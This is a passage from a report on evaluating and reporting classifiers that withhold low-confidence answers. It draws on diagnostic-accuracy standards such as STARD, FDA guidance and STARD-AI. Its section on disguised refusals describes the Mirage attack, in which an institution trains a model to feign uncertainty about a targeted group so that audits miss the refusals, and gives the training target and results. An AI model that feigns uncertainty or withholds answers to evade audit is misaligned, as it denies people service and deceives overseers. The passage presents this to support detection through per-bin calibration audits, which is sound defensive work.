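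Their main example is a CT scan for bladder cancer that was inconclusive for 111 patients, or 15%. The scan was 99% accurate when the analysis left those patients out, but it gave a correct result for only 84% of all patients. Under the study's plan, patients with an inconclusive scan would still have needed a bladder examination, just like those with a positive scan. When the analysis counted both groups as positive, the share of positive results that were really cancer fell from 99% to 58%.

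Shinkins and colleagues separate valid inconclusive results, where the test worked but the answer was unclear, from invalid ones, where the test failed or its result was missing. Repeating the test may fix an invalid result, but after a valid inconclusive result it will usually give another unclear answer. A report on a gate can separate low-confidence answers from unreadable outputs in the same way.

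They recommend a table that shows positive, negative and valid inconclusive results separately for people with and without the disease. Invalid results should be reported outside the table, with their causes, because a failed test can also be informative. In one heart ultrasound study, for instance, doctors' ability to read the image was related to the weight of calcium deposits on the valve.

The EQUATOR Network, which promotes standards for health research, explains the current STARD rule in *Indeterminate results*. Researchers should report how often inconclusive results occur and why. They can also calculate accuracy in the worst case, counting every inconclusive result as wrong, and in the best case, counting every one as right. In the example, accuracy ranges from 56.8% to 96.8% for the working gate and from 5.9% to 99.9% for the collapsed gate. The width of the range is the share of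 cases withheld, so a reader who sees both ends can spot the collapse. Grading forced answers replaces the range with a single estimate, which is 83.8% for both gates.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), a nonbinding document from the US medical device regulator, also warns against discarding unclear results. It recommends accounting for everyone tested, including those left out of the analysis, and breaking down unclear results by the patients' true condition. It also recommends reporting fractions as well as percentages, with 95% confidence intervals. These would help with the collapsed gate, which answers so few cases that its accuracy is hard to measure. If 1 of its 60 answers is wrong, the measured error rate is 1.7%, but the interval runs from about 0.3% to 8.9%.

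The FDA allows researchers to check only a random subset of patients against the best available test, provided they adjust the calculations for it. But it rejects checking only the cases where two tests disagree and treating the rest as correct, because both tests can be wrong even when they agree. An operator would make the same mistake by asking an expert to grade only the escalated cases on which the reviewer and the classifier disagreed.

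*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD with 18 new or modified items for studies of AI. The items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* include how researchers handled inconclusive results, whether they chose cut-offs in advance, and whether the system's outputs are stored and open to audit. The item on inconclusive results doesn't require forced answers. It requires researchers only to report how they handled such results, so a study could satisfy it by stating that it excluded them all.

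Disclosure matters even when researchers choose the inconclusive range carefully. In *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, Landsheer (2018) notes that two established methods for setting this range can make the remaining results highly certain but exclude large groups of patients.

### Refusals disguised as uncertainty

An institution could also make a gate withhold too much on purpose. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model output low confidence for them and sends them through a long review that many will abandon.

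The researchers built such an attack, called Mirage. The lender trains the model normally on most people. For the targeted group, it trains the model to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers while still slightly favouring the right one. With $C$ classes, the right class gets a target probability of

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}.$$

With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the target is 0.6 for the right answer and 0.4 for the wrong one. A gate with a threshold of 0.81 would then withhold answers that are nearly always right. An audit of the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the model's answers hardly change.

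| Task | Targeted group | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after | Error in the targeted confidence bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan repayment | Applicants under 35 with low credit scores who want a home-improvement loan | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Predicting high income | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Estimating age from a photograph | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
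| Classifying pictures (CIFAR-100) | Willow trees | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

The proposed check looks for answers that are right much more often than their confidence implies. An auditor supplies labelled reference cases, and the institution runs its model on them. The institution then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show whether the calibration error in every confidence bin is below an agreed limit. The auditor learns the result but not the model's parameters, and the institution cannot invent the confidence scores.

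Checking each bin matters because a small targeted group barely affects the overall average. The tampered loan model had an overall calibration error of 0.029, lower than the 0.066 of the untampered CIFAR-100 model. Any limit on overall error strict enough to flag the loan model would therefore also flag the CIFAR-100 model.

The proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case for the loan model, or about 7 minutes for 1,000 cases on a laptop. For the age model, the researchers estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take almost four days and transfer more than a terabyte.

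The check also needs enough reference cases from the targeted group. The attack became much harder to detect as the researchers removed these cases. A weaker attack is also harder to detect, but it is less useful to the institution. A model can be badly calibrated without any intent to deceive, so a failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove intent.

An institution can refuse to serve a group even when its model's confidence scores are calibrated. The income model was right on about 76% of the targeted people. If an institution gave every one of them a confidence of 0.76, the scores would be calibrated, and a gate at 0.81 would withhold the whole group's answers. The institution could also set an unreasonably strict threshold or add a separate input filter without affecting the calibration of the model's scores. An auditor would therefore also need coverage and forced-answer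 accuracy for each group. In the loan experiment, the tampered model was right on 93.7% of the targeted applicants, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that it was genuinely uncertain about them.

### What a report on a gate should state

- The number of cases received, and how many the system acted on, held, escalated, refused or failed to process.
- Coverage and selective risk at the threshold in use, as fractions with confidence intervals.
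- The share of forced answers that were right, how many were graded, and how the operator chose them.
- The false-abstention rate.
- What the confidence score measures, which version of the model produced it, and how well it ranks recent cases.
- How and when the operator set the threshold, and on how many labelled cases.
- The assumed costs of errors, holds and reviews, with the total cost compared with acting on everything and withholding everything.
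- The same results for each relevant group and source of cases.
- How long people waited for a decision, and how many holds expired.
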